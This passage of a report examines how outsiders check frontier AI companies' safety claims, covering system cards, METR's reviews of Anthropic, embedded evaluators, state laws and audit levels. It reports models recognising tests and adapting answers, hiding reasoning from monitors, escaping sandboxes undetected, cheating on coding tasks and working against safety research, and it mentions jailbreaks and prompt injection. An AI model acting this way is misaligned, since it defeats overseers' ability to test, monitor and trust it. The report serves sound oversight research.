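Barrett and colleagues do not report any change that DeepMind made in response to their review. Their paper is dated 23 April 2026, and it is unclear whether DeepMind has changed its argument or tests since then. The review came too late to affect the original release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which people had been using for about a year. The review took four person-months, which is modest by the standards of safety engineering, but AI companies may release a new model before such a review is finished.

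### Simula's analysis of an Anthropic card

Simula's researchers compared Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. They judged the documents rather than the models, which nobody could have tested at the time because Anthropic had shut them down worldwide to comply with a US export-control order. If a company withdraws a model, outsiders may no longer be able to check claims they could have tested a week earlier.

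Outsiders could not repeat several of the strongest benchmark results, even with the models available, because the results depended on Anthropic's internal testing software, its own evaluation methods, very large computing budgets, or settings that customers could not use. Simula found similar practices at OpenAI and Google. It thought Anthropic disclosed more than either company about how its models compared with competitors' and about test material in the training data, but it also found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about that test material.

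Simula's harshest criticism was that Anthropic reported Mythos 5's safety declines under a reassuring headline. AISI had found the model about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research, meaning that it worked against attempts to test and evaluate its behaviour. Mythos 5 was also worse at handling self-harm risks and at resisting prompt injection, the kind of hidden instruction used in the EchoLeak attack on Copilot. Simula saw comparable declines in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5.

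A sevenfold increase is hard to interpret without the underlying rates, because a rise from 0.1 to 0.7 per cent would call for a different response from a rise from 10 to 70 per cent. Anthropic still deserves credit for including an unfavourable result in its own card, where outsiders could find it. Careful readers don't need access to the model to check the complaint that the summary was too positive.

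Simula also objected to a safeguard that lowers the model's performance on some advanced tasks without telling the user. The safeguard makes replication harder because a lower score than Anthropic reported could mean either that the published score is wrong or that the safeguard was active during the outsider's test.

### Surveys of what companies leave out

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, measures disclosure by scoring companies on 100 indicators covering how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The 2025 edition covered 13 companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The average was about 40, down from 58 the year before. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used for training, and what happened after release.

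Part of the fall in the average may be due to the researchers changing some of the indicators and adding companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, rather than to companies becoming more secretive. The gap between IBM and the lowest scorers is better evidence because it comes from a single edition. It suggests that a company can disclose far more than most do and stay in business, though IBM's models are not among the most capable.

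The 2025 AI Agent Index, by researchers at Cambridge, MIT and other universities, covered 30 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. For 25, the developers had published no results from internal safety tests, and for 23 there were no results from outside testers. Only four agents had a system card of their own.

These indexes are useful for finding missing information, but they can't be used to verify what companies publish. A company might score well by describing many tests that nobody else can run. Neither index reports the share of a document's main safety claims that outside researchers could replicate, which would be more useful to them.

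### When a model recognises the test

Even when anyone can repeat a test, its results are less informative if the model recognises that it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, December 2026) covers this and related problems. In one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 per cent of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. OpenAI has also found that its newer models can often recognise tests and may then give the answers evaluators expect, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

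Suppose a safe model passes every test, while an unsafe one misbehaves in 60 per cent of the tests it does not recognise as tests. If it recognises none of them, the unsafe model has a 0.4^10 chance of passing ten in a row, about one in 10,000, so ten passes would be strong evidence that a model is safe.

Now suppose the unsafe model recognises 96 per cent of tests, always behaves well on those, and has a 40 per cent chance of passing each of the others. Its chance of passing a single test rises to 0.96 + 0.04 × 0.4 = 0.976, and its chance of passing ten in a row to about 78 per cent. Since a safe model would also pass, ten passes do little to distinguish the two. Repeating the tests elsewhere would produce the same uninformative result.

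Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test in 96 per cent of runs, but this does not show that it was sure or that it behaved differently as a result. If a model were equally suspicious during ordinary work, it could not tell tests from ordinary work, and its test results would remain informative. The worst case is a model that can tell them apart and has something to hide.

Evaluators can look for signs of this in the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but that check is getting weaker. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing down any steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could only do this with problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving particular things out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to do this over tens of thousands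 of words. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) concluded in the technical report behind the findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening faster than they had expected.

AISI also measured how often models could escape a sandbox, a restricted test environment, without being detected by software that monitored only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 succeeded in 45 per cent of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 per cent of all runs, so about 16 in every 100 runs ended in an undetected escape. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The public could not repeat this test because they have no access to that version.

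Test recognition also complicates arguments like DeepMind's. A model that correctly works out that it is being tested shows some situational awareness, one of the two abilities DeepMind argued Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked. DeepMind set a more specific threshold than that, so a single remark from a newer model that it is being tested does not refute the same argument for that model. But it does make the claim that the model lacks situational awareness harder to rely on, so the argument depends more on the stealth tests.

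Evaluators can make tests more realistic, for instance by giving the model believable files and tool responses. The most realistic material comes from actual use. Before OpenAI lets staff use a model outside its research sandboxes, it replays records of work done with its coding assistant, Codex, to see how the new model behaves. Such a test should be harder for a model to recognise, but only OpenAI has the records.

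## Reviewers with inside access to AI companies

A company can show chosen reviewers evidence that nobody else outside it can see, such as OpenAI's records of how people use Codex. These reviewers get access to non-public models, documents or staff on agreed terms, which usually include confidentiality. They don't work for the company, but they need its permission, whereas the cryptographers who broke SIKE needed only a published design.

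METR, a nonprofit evaluator, published three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and May 2026. The reviews are detailed enough for readers to trace what changed in response to METR's questions.

### A wrong answer about training

Anthropic's first risk report, a pilot, covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic argued that these models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage, partly because Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks.

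Training can make a model's written reasoning less useful for spotting bad intentions. For example, a model might write "I'll fake the test result" and then fake it. If training penalises that sentence, the model may learn to leave it out and still fake the result.

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), a small METR team had access from 20 August 2025 to the unredacted report, a critique by another Anthropic team and sample data from earlier tests. METR also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that training had not penalised the model for writing about deception.

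Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. In the published version, Anthropic said that METR's questions had exposed internal miscommunication about this and that the work had helped speed up changes in its practices.

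This is good evidence that inside access can correct a safety argument, since an outsider could not have known that the first answer was wrong. But Anthropic found the error, by checking its own records. METR could not directly verify some other figures, such as Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation went into Opus 4 than into an earlier model. METR had permission to interview employees who had not seen the checklist answers, but it completed only one interview before publishing. That employee's account broadly matched the answers, which is weak confirmation.

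An early draft of METR's review listed 23 objections, six of them significant. The final version listed 12, three of them significant. Some of the 12 were new, so METR dropped more than 11 of the original objections.

Three significant objections remained, all about gaps in the argument. METR thought Opus 4 might have learned to conceal bad aims without ever reasoning about them in writing. It might have learned to recognise tests in the same way, which would weaken the results of Anthropic's alignment tests (which check whether a model has harmful aims). Anthropic also had not explained how complicated sabotage, such as poisoning a later model's training data, would have to be. METR still agreed that the risk was low, partly because Opus 4's abilities were limited.

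Anthropic had the right to review METR's text before publication under a confidentiality agreement, but made no changes. METR also assessed the redactions in Anthropic's own report and found them small and reasonable. Anthropic added some information about how the models differed at METR's suggestion.

### The original and revised reports on Opus 4.6

METR's second review covered the February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR read five passages that the public could not see, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, though it had two major objections to the reasoning.

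The first was that Anthropic relied heavily on artificial test scenarios without examining closely whether the model recognised them as tests. METR also knew of misbehaviour that the alignment tests had missed. On one set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10 per cent of runs, probably over twice as often as its predecessor, although METR called the comparison loose. Minor misbehaviour of this kind suggests that the tests could have missed something worse, though it doesn't show that a model has dangerous goals.

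The second objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could not do. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought that better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had first said that this was likely or already possible, but they all changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them.

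Even without that problem, the survey was too small to establish much. If 17 per cent of all staff had believed the model could replace such a researcher, there would have been about a 1 in 20 chance that a random sample of 16 included none of them. The survey also measured opinions about the model rather than its performance.

Through its access, METR learned of problems that readers of Anthropic's report would not have known about. Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for ones that might reward a model for seeking power, and it told METR privately that the scan had failed on 4 per cent of them. A basic human check of those tasks largely reassured METR. Anthropic also disclosed flaws in a test of whether the model could complete a suspicious side task unnoticed. The flaws probably made the model look more capable than it was, but METR took them as a sign that other experiments might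 have undetected problems too. METR was able to publish both the scan failure and the flaws in the test.

METR sent Anthropic its draft review on 25 February and received a revised report on 3 March. METR then removed two significant and six minor objections, along with one point that Anthropic had already mostly settled in private. One of the significant objections was that Anthropic considered only one stage of training as a likely source of dangerous goals. METR had mostly accepted Anthropic's claim that its training was unlikely to produce such goals, and after the revision it accepted the claim fully. It was still unsure whether Opus 4.6 could hide bad aims from the alignment tests, and it kept both of its major objections.

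It is less clear whether the public report changed. METR wrote that it expected Anthropic to update the public version to resemble the March draft, but this does not confirm that Anthropic published the revision. METR also promised another review if the final text differed in important ways.

### A conclusion without enough evidence

In May 2026, METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report about AI systems automating research. Opus 4.6 had scored near the maximum on most of Anthropic's tests of independent work, so those tests could no longer measure the limits of its abilities. According to METR, Anthropic therefore based its argument mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

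This time METR found the evidence inadequate. It criticised the survey's small size, framing and coarse answer options, and cited its own earlier research showing that people judge such questions badly. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. This affected only one of 16 answers and barely changed the total, but it shows why somebody should check even simple figures against the original data. A larger gap in the argument was that AI could speed up research dangerously before it could do all of the research itself.

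METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion if Anthropic's report had been its only evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because nobody had reported Opus 4.6 automating a major field of research since the model's release. METR had used similar reasoning in March, when it said weeks of public use without a serious incident had increased its confidence.

That was reasonable for a model already in use, but it would not have helped anyone decide whether to release the model, because the reassuring evidence came from releasing it.

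As with the March review, METR published an original and an updated version and said it expected the public report to change. Again, that does not confirm that the report changed.

### What the three reviews changed

| Change | Kind | Evidence that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| More detail on how the models differed, October 2025 | Wording | METR's account of the published report |
| Corrected account of pressure on written reasoning, October 2025 | Analysis | METR's and Anthropic's accounts |
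| Faster changes to the way Anthropic trains models, October 2025 | Company practice | Anthropic's statement |
| Revised argument about sabotage by Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Wording and analysis | METR saw the draft and expected publication |
| Revised argument about automated research, May 2026 | Wording and analysis | METR expected publication |

None of these five changes altered a model that people were already using. The change in training practice came closest, because it could affect later models. Anthropic said the change was meant to make those models' written reasoning more honest and easier to monitor, but that statement doesn't show that it did. The only known repairs to a working system came from separate testing of Anthropic's internal safeguards. METR (2026) reports that this testing found several new weaknesses, some of which have since been fixed.

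The reviews were unlikely to lead to a model's withdrawal because the models were in use before METR finished, and METR agreed each time that the risk was low. A reviewer who accepts that conclusion can ask for a better argument but has little reason to demand a different product. Outside review will face a harder test when a reviewer thinks a model the company wants to sell is too dangerous.

### One assessment across four companies

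METR's next project examined the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally, whether or not the companies planned to release them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the procedure.

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored them.
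2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication.

The companies could comment on the draft, but it did not need their approval. This gave METR more freedom than it had in March, when Anthropic could have vetoed the entire review.

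A company could leave without METR telling the public at any time before it approved the use of its information, so readers can't be sure that only four companies started. Companies could also redact or anonymise information, and METR mentioned this only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

METR acknowledged that wanting to keep good relations with the companies affected both the exit option and how often it challenged redactions. It also said that it left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little to do with its main question, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Avoiding comparisons may have been necessary to get four competitors to take part, but it makes the report less useful to anyone who wants to know which company is the most careful.

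### METR's team at Anthropic

Reviews of finished models and reports miss some of the risk. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests just before release could not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It also pointed out that much depends on a company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model.

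On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the team's six members can use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessors can. Anthropic also supplied computers and office space.

Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto the METR team's conclusions. Anthropic can still require METR to remove certain sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and mentions early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

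Five days later METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which still followed the old rules. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but did not redact anything.

METR's first studies with much wider access appeared on 5 November. One of them, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In it, METR said it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster.

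So METR had access to more than in earlier reviews, but its readers saw less of the important evidence. In March, by contrast, Anthropic's redactions had little influence on METR's conclusions. The subject may explain much of the difference, since details of how a company speeds up its research are valuable to competitors. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers could tell how much they were taking on trust.

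The wider access also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements, and Brinsa (2026) described the difference in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, but not yet twice as fast. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

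METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also published on 5 November, that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought they might already have crossed the company's threshold for an early warning. The public learned this 16 weeks after 15 July, a long delay for an early warning.

### OpenAI's four assessors

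Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also promised employee-like access in September. On 16 November 2026 the company announced agreements with four organisations. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the organisations can publish their findings independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

As written, this is an improvement on OpenAI's earlier terms. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that OpenAI reviewed and approved outside assessors' publications for confidentiality and accuracy. OpenAI's contracts treated even the output of an unreleased model as confidential.

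| Reviewer and company | Scope | Length | Particular limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at four companies | Risks from AI agents used internally | One month | Companies could leave silently and redact |
| METR at Anthropic | Models and safety practices | Ongoing | Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models undermine safeguards | Four months | OpenAI must confirm some staff statements |
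| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not announced | One training run in the first phase |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of internal alignment tests | Six weeks | No published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training | Not announced | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research will put six people inside OpenAI. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo said it would examine whether training rewards models for undermining safeguards, whether tests can provoke this behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning would notice it.

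*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's publication terms. OpenAI may ask for redactions to protect confidential information but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If Apollo finds the system's logs, it can report the gap, subject to redaction. Otherwise, it needs OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it cannot repeat the claim. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but it also gives the company control over evidence that only its employees can provide.

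Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms for six weeks of access, due to begin in early December. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but cannot publish results about any such model. The public may therefore learn nothing from Transluce about the models whose risks are hardest to examine from outside.

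Transluce can report which access requests OpenAI refused and can take disputes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive an unredacted copy of Transluce's findings, so someone outside OpenAI's management will know what the company removed.

Transluce said its access was not "employee-like". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale made the same complaint about the whole programme. Only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx said employees help reviewers find their blind spots. METR's experience in 2025 supports this, because a reviewer who relies on a company's prepared answers may not know which ones to question.

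OpenAI replied that embedded assessments do not yet have established standards and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees OpenAI has not already approved. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and thought the four organisations were good choices, but concluded that it did not fulfil Altman's promise.

### Independence and staffing

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), SE Gyges argued that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thought the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR from reviewing Anthropic.

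METR's record weakens part of this criticism. METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate and announced that it had redacted most of the important material, which a reviewer eager to please the company would be unlikely to do. Any bias is more likely to affect what METR leaves out, as its own account of the four-company project suggests, and readers can't easily check for omissions.

Gyges's argument about authority is stronger. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors, while Anthropic invited METR and can end the arrangement. METR can embarrass the company by publishing but has no power to stop a release.

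OpenAI's assessors also differ in how independent they are. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers and publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work, and cited a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly refused, which is some evidence of its independence.

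Few organisations do this work. METR has agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and tentatively planned to repeat its four-company assessment in late 2026. If METR overlooks a kind of risk at one company, it may well overlook the same kind at the others. Six people also cannot follow everything at a company that trains several models a year, and even the review of DeepMind's single safety case took three months.

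### Findings that nobody else can repeat

When Castryck and Decru broke SIKE, other cryptographers could run their code the same day. By contrast, nobody outside Anthropic and METR can check the November estimate of how fast Anthropic's research is moving, or whether METR misread the figures behind it, because those figures are confidential. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes a second opinion especially valuable.

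Ajeya Cotra argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the field is not yet ready to rely on auditors. Auditors need clear claims and settled ways of testing them. But companies make few standardised claims about safety, and there is no accepted way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. Cotra therefore wanted evidence published so that many people could work out how to interpret it. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, similarly said that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter as well as access.

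Companies have legitimate reasons for keeping some of this evidence private. It could help criminals as well as competitors, and every organisation that holds it is another target. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole a key to its accounts for public models in March 2026 and systematically probed its systems in May. It believes they reached nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security. A small university group that wanted to repeat METR's work would need similar protection before a company could reasonably share the same files.

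## What would let outside review change frontier AI systems

Few research groups could meet the security demands for inside access, so most outside researchers will have to work with what AI companies publish and sell. The older cases suggest they also need a system that stays the same long enough to test, an agreed standard of failure, time before release, legal protection, and somebody with the power to act on a bad result.

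### Stable versions and published tests

Unlike a cipher, a commercial AI system often changes while outsiders are testing it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists things a company can change without retraining the model, including its hidden instructions, its filters, the tools it can use and the rules for choosing which model handles a request. If an outsider gets a worse result than the system card reports, the card may be wrong, or the company may have since changed the system.

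Models also change before release. According to a comment on the forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4, found a great deal of scheming and deception, and advised Anthropic not to deploy it. The commenter thought it strange that Anthropic had not hired Apollo again to test the final model. Apollo's result was weak evidence about the released model, whether that model was better or worse.

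Researchers can keep studying the same version of an open-weight model such as gpt-oss because anyone can keep a copy. For other models, companies could let researchers use each version described in a system card, with the same settings, for a fixed period after release. Researchers would also need to confirm that they had the right version. A model can be identified by its last layer, but OpenAI and Google have restricted the cheapest way of reading that layer.

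DeepMind published its scheming tests, but many evaluators leave out details that others need to interpret a result. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a standard document to accompany AI evaluations and supply those details.

Publishing a test can make it less reliable, because a company may train its next model on the questions, deliberately or not. To detect this, evaluators can keep some questions private. If a model gets 95 per cent of the published questions right but only 60 per cent of equally hard unpublished ones, it was probably trained on the published ones. Brundage and colleagues also suggest planting distinctive text in a test, so evaluators can later check whether a model has learned it.

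### Failure criteria fixed in advance

DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro did not define "severe harm", but state laws now offer a definition. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that Illinois defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have contributed in a particular way, for example by giving expert help with a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control. California uses the same figures.

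That defines a catastrophe, but reviewers need a result they can observe before one happens. Companies set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, though some are hard to apply. Even with access similar to an employee's, METR could conclude only that Anthropic's models might have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Brundage and colleagues recommend pre-registration, a practice from the sciences in which researchers write down their question, measure and criterion for success before they see any results. Suppose a company announces before testing that it will not let a model work unsupervised if the model completes more than 5 of 100 sabotage tasks unnoticed. If the model then completes 7, the company can still go ahead, but it has to explain why it ignored its own limit. Without the announcement, it could have called 7 out of 100 reassuringly low.

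Some companies also publish a model spec, which describes how their models should behave. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* proposes that these companies regularly report how well their models follow the whole spec, including test results and serious violations. Outsiders could then hold a company to a standard it chose itself, as critics held the French government to its promises about StopCovid. Specs mostly cover ordinary behaviour, which customers can test more easily than the risk of a catastrophe.

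### Time to review before release

NIST gives the public at least 90 days to comment on the draft of a new formal standard. But Illinois requires a developer to publish a report on a new model only by the time of its release, so the public may have no time to comment before then.

Government testers get access earlier. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak in six hours. A universal jailbreak is a method of getting past a model's safeguards on many kinds of forbidden requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed this. AISI's test probably led to a repair before millions of people used the system, but according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI was unable to verify the final safeguards properly.

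Companies could give the public more time to review a safety case without delaying a release, because much of the case does not depend on the final test scores. DeepMind's claim that a scheming model needs both stealth and situational awareness was ready for criticism before anyone had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the reviewers needed no access to the model to produce their CrowdStrike counterexample. If a company published its argument and test plan while a model was in training, outsiders could find such problems early enough for the company to add a test.

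Even this would be too late for some risks, because staff may use a model for months before the public does.

### Legal protection and a way to report flaws

In 2022 the US Justice Department said it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (2026), Ilona Cohen of the bug-bounty company HackerOne says this policy does not necessarily cover all AI research. For example, a researcher who shows that a chatbot gives dangerous advice to suicidal users has not found a security hole in the usual sense.

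In 2024, companies' own promises had a similar gap. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* found that these promises protected some security research but mostly not safety research. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. A company can also end a study without suing anyone, by closing the researcher's account.

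In January 2026, HackerOne introduced a standard promise for companies not to take legal action over good-faith AI testing, and to support the researcher if somebody else does. It covers only companies that choose to adopt it. Anthropic's separate disclosure policy supports researchers' right to publish flaws but asks them to coordinate the timing.

A dispute in October 2026 showed that it matters who interprets the rules of a bug-bounty programme. Cathedral, a security start-up, ran AI agents against Anthropic under Anthropic's programme. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese report based on *The Washington Post*, says that the agents got in through other companies' business software in less than 12 hours. They reached salary details and staff conversations about advanced models, but not the models themselves.

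Anthropic closed the route the same day and stopped using the affected software until its supplier had confirmed a fix. It also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the findings, breaking the bounty rules and failing to disclose everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had accessed as little data as possible. The test led to a repair, but the dispute might discourage a less confident research group from trying something similar. An independent referee for such disputes would make promises of legal protection more reliable.

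Researchers also need somewhere to send findings that are not security flaws. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws, company disclosure programmes that cover more than security, and a shared system for passing a report to every company whose products may be affected. The shared system would have helped with Whisper Leak, which affected many companies' models.

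California and Illinois let members of the public report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but the definition is too narrow to cover most research. The Senate-passed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* counts a model's deception of its developer only if it happens outside a test meant to provoke it, so a researcher who provokes it in an experiment has nothing to report under this heading. Officials must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

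### Publishing duties and the power to refuse

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 mostly require large AI developers to publish and report information. The European Union's AI Act also gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, power over whether a company can offer a model.

| Law | Main duties | Takes effect | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 15 days | January 2026 | Fines, but no safety approval |
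| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 | Fines, but no safety approval |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | Fines, but no safety approval |
| EU AI Act | Assess, manage and disclose risks | Commission's powers over general-purpose models since August 2026 | The Commission can restrict a model's access to the market |

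A safety framework describes how a company assesses and manages catastrophic risks. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, SB 53 sets no particular standards for these disclosures. The law firm Akerman points out that neither California nor New York has a clear way to verify that developers follow their frameworks. Illinois's audits should help to fill that gap.

If a company's framework promises ten tests for biological weapons before each release, an Illinois auditor can check that the company ran all ten, but does not have to decide whether they were enough or the right ones. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the company may forbid copying or even note-taking. Neither is allowed to have a financial interest in the other, but the company chooses and pays the auditor. The company must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving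 it.

Illinois can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a first fine is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. From 2027, these developers must also file a statement with the state before operating a frontier model there, but the statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details, not the model's safety.

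These laws still give outsiders some new leverage. In Illinois, a company breaks the law if it ignores its own framework or makes materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A researcher who finds a contradiction between a company's claims and its model can take the evidence to the attorney general, though only the attorney general can sue. But a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less.

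The Commission's powers are stronger. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026), since 2 August the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies do not need the Commission's approval before each release, so its role is closer to Debra Bowen's power to withdraw a voting machine than to advance certification. The Act also sets up a scientific panel of independent experts who can alert the Commission to a dangerous model, which gives outside researchers a specific group to persuade.

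The US government has also shown that it can force a developer to withdraw a model. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a June executive order that called for a voluntary framework that would let the government examine leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks.

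The government has the power to withdraw a model that quickly, but outsiders can't tell what evidence would persuade it. In early November, *The Information* reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. NIST, by contrast, publishes its criteria, the comments it receives and its reasons. Without similar disclosure for AI models, researchers can't design tests to answer the question officials are asking, or find out afterwards whether the tests affected the decision.

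### Four levels of audit

Brundage and colleagues argue that publication alone cannot justify trust in frontier AI companies, because some important details have to stay confidential, others make sense only to experts, and readers cannot tell whether a company has softened or withheld bad results. They want independent auditors with deep access to non-public information to check companies' claims, much as accountants check financial statements.

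They also want auditors to examine whole companies. An audit can correctly assess a well-guarded public product but miss a riskier model that only staff use. Parts that are safe separately may be dangerous together, such as a harmless chatbot and powerful tools. A company may also protect its public service well but its stored models badly, which could let a thief steal a model and run it without safeguards.

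The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs are the paper's own rough estimates.

| Level | What auditors do | What they could still miss | Estimated cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Test one system for weeks or a few months, relying heavily on the company's statements | Undisclosed systems and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 | Spend months repeating some internal tests, reading documents and interviewing staff | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
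| AAL-3 | Monitor the company for years, with full access to its models | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Verify hardware and records continuously, assuming the company may cheat | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

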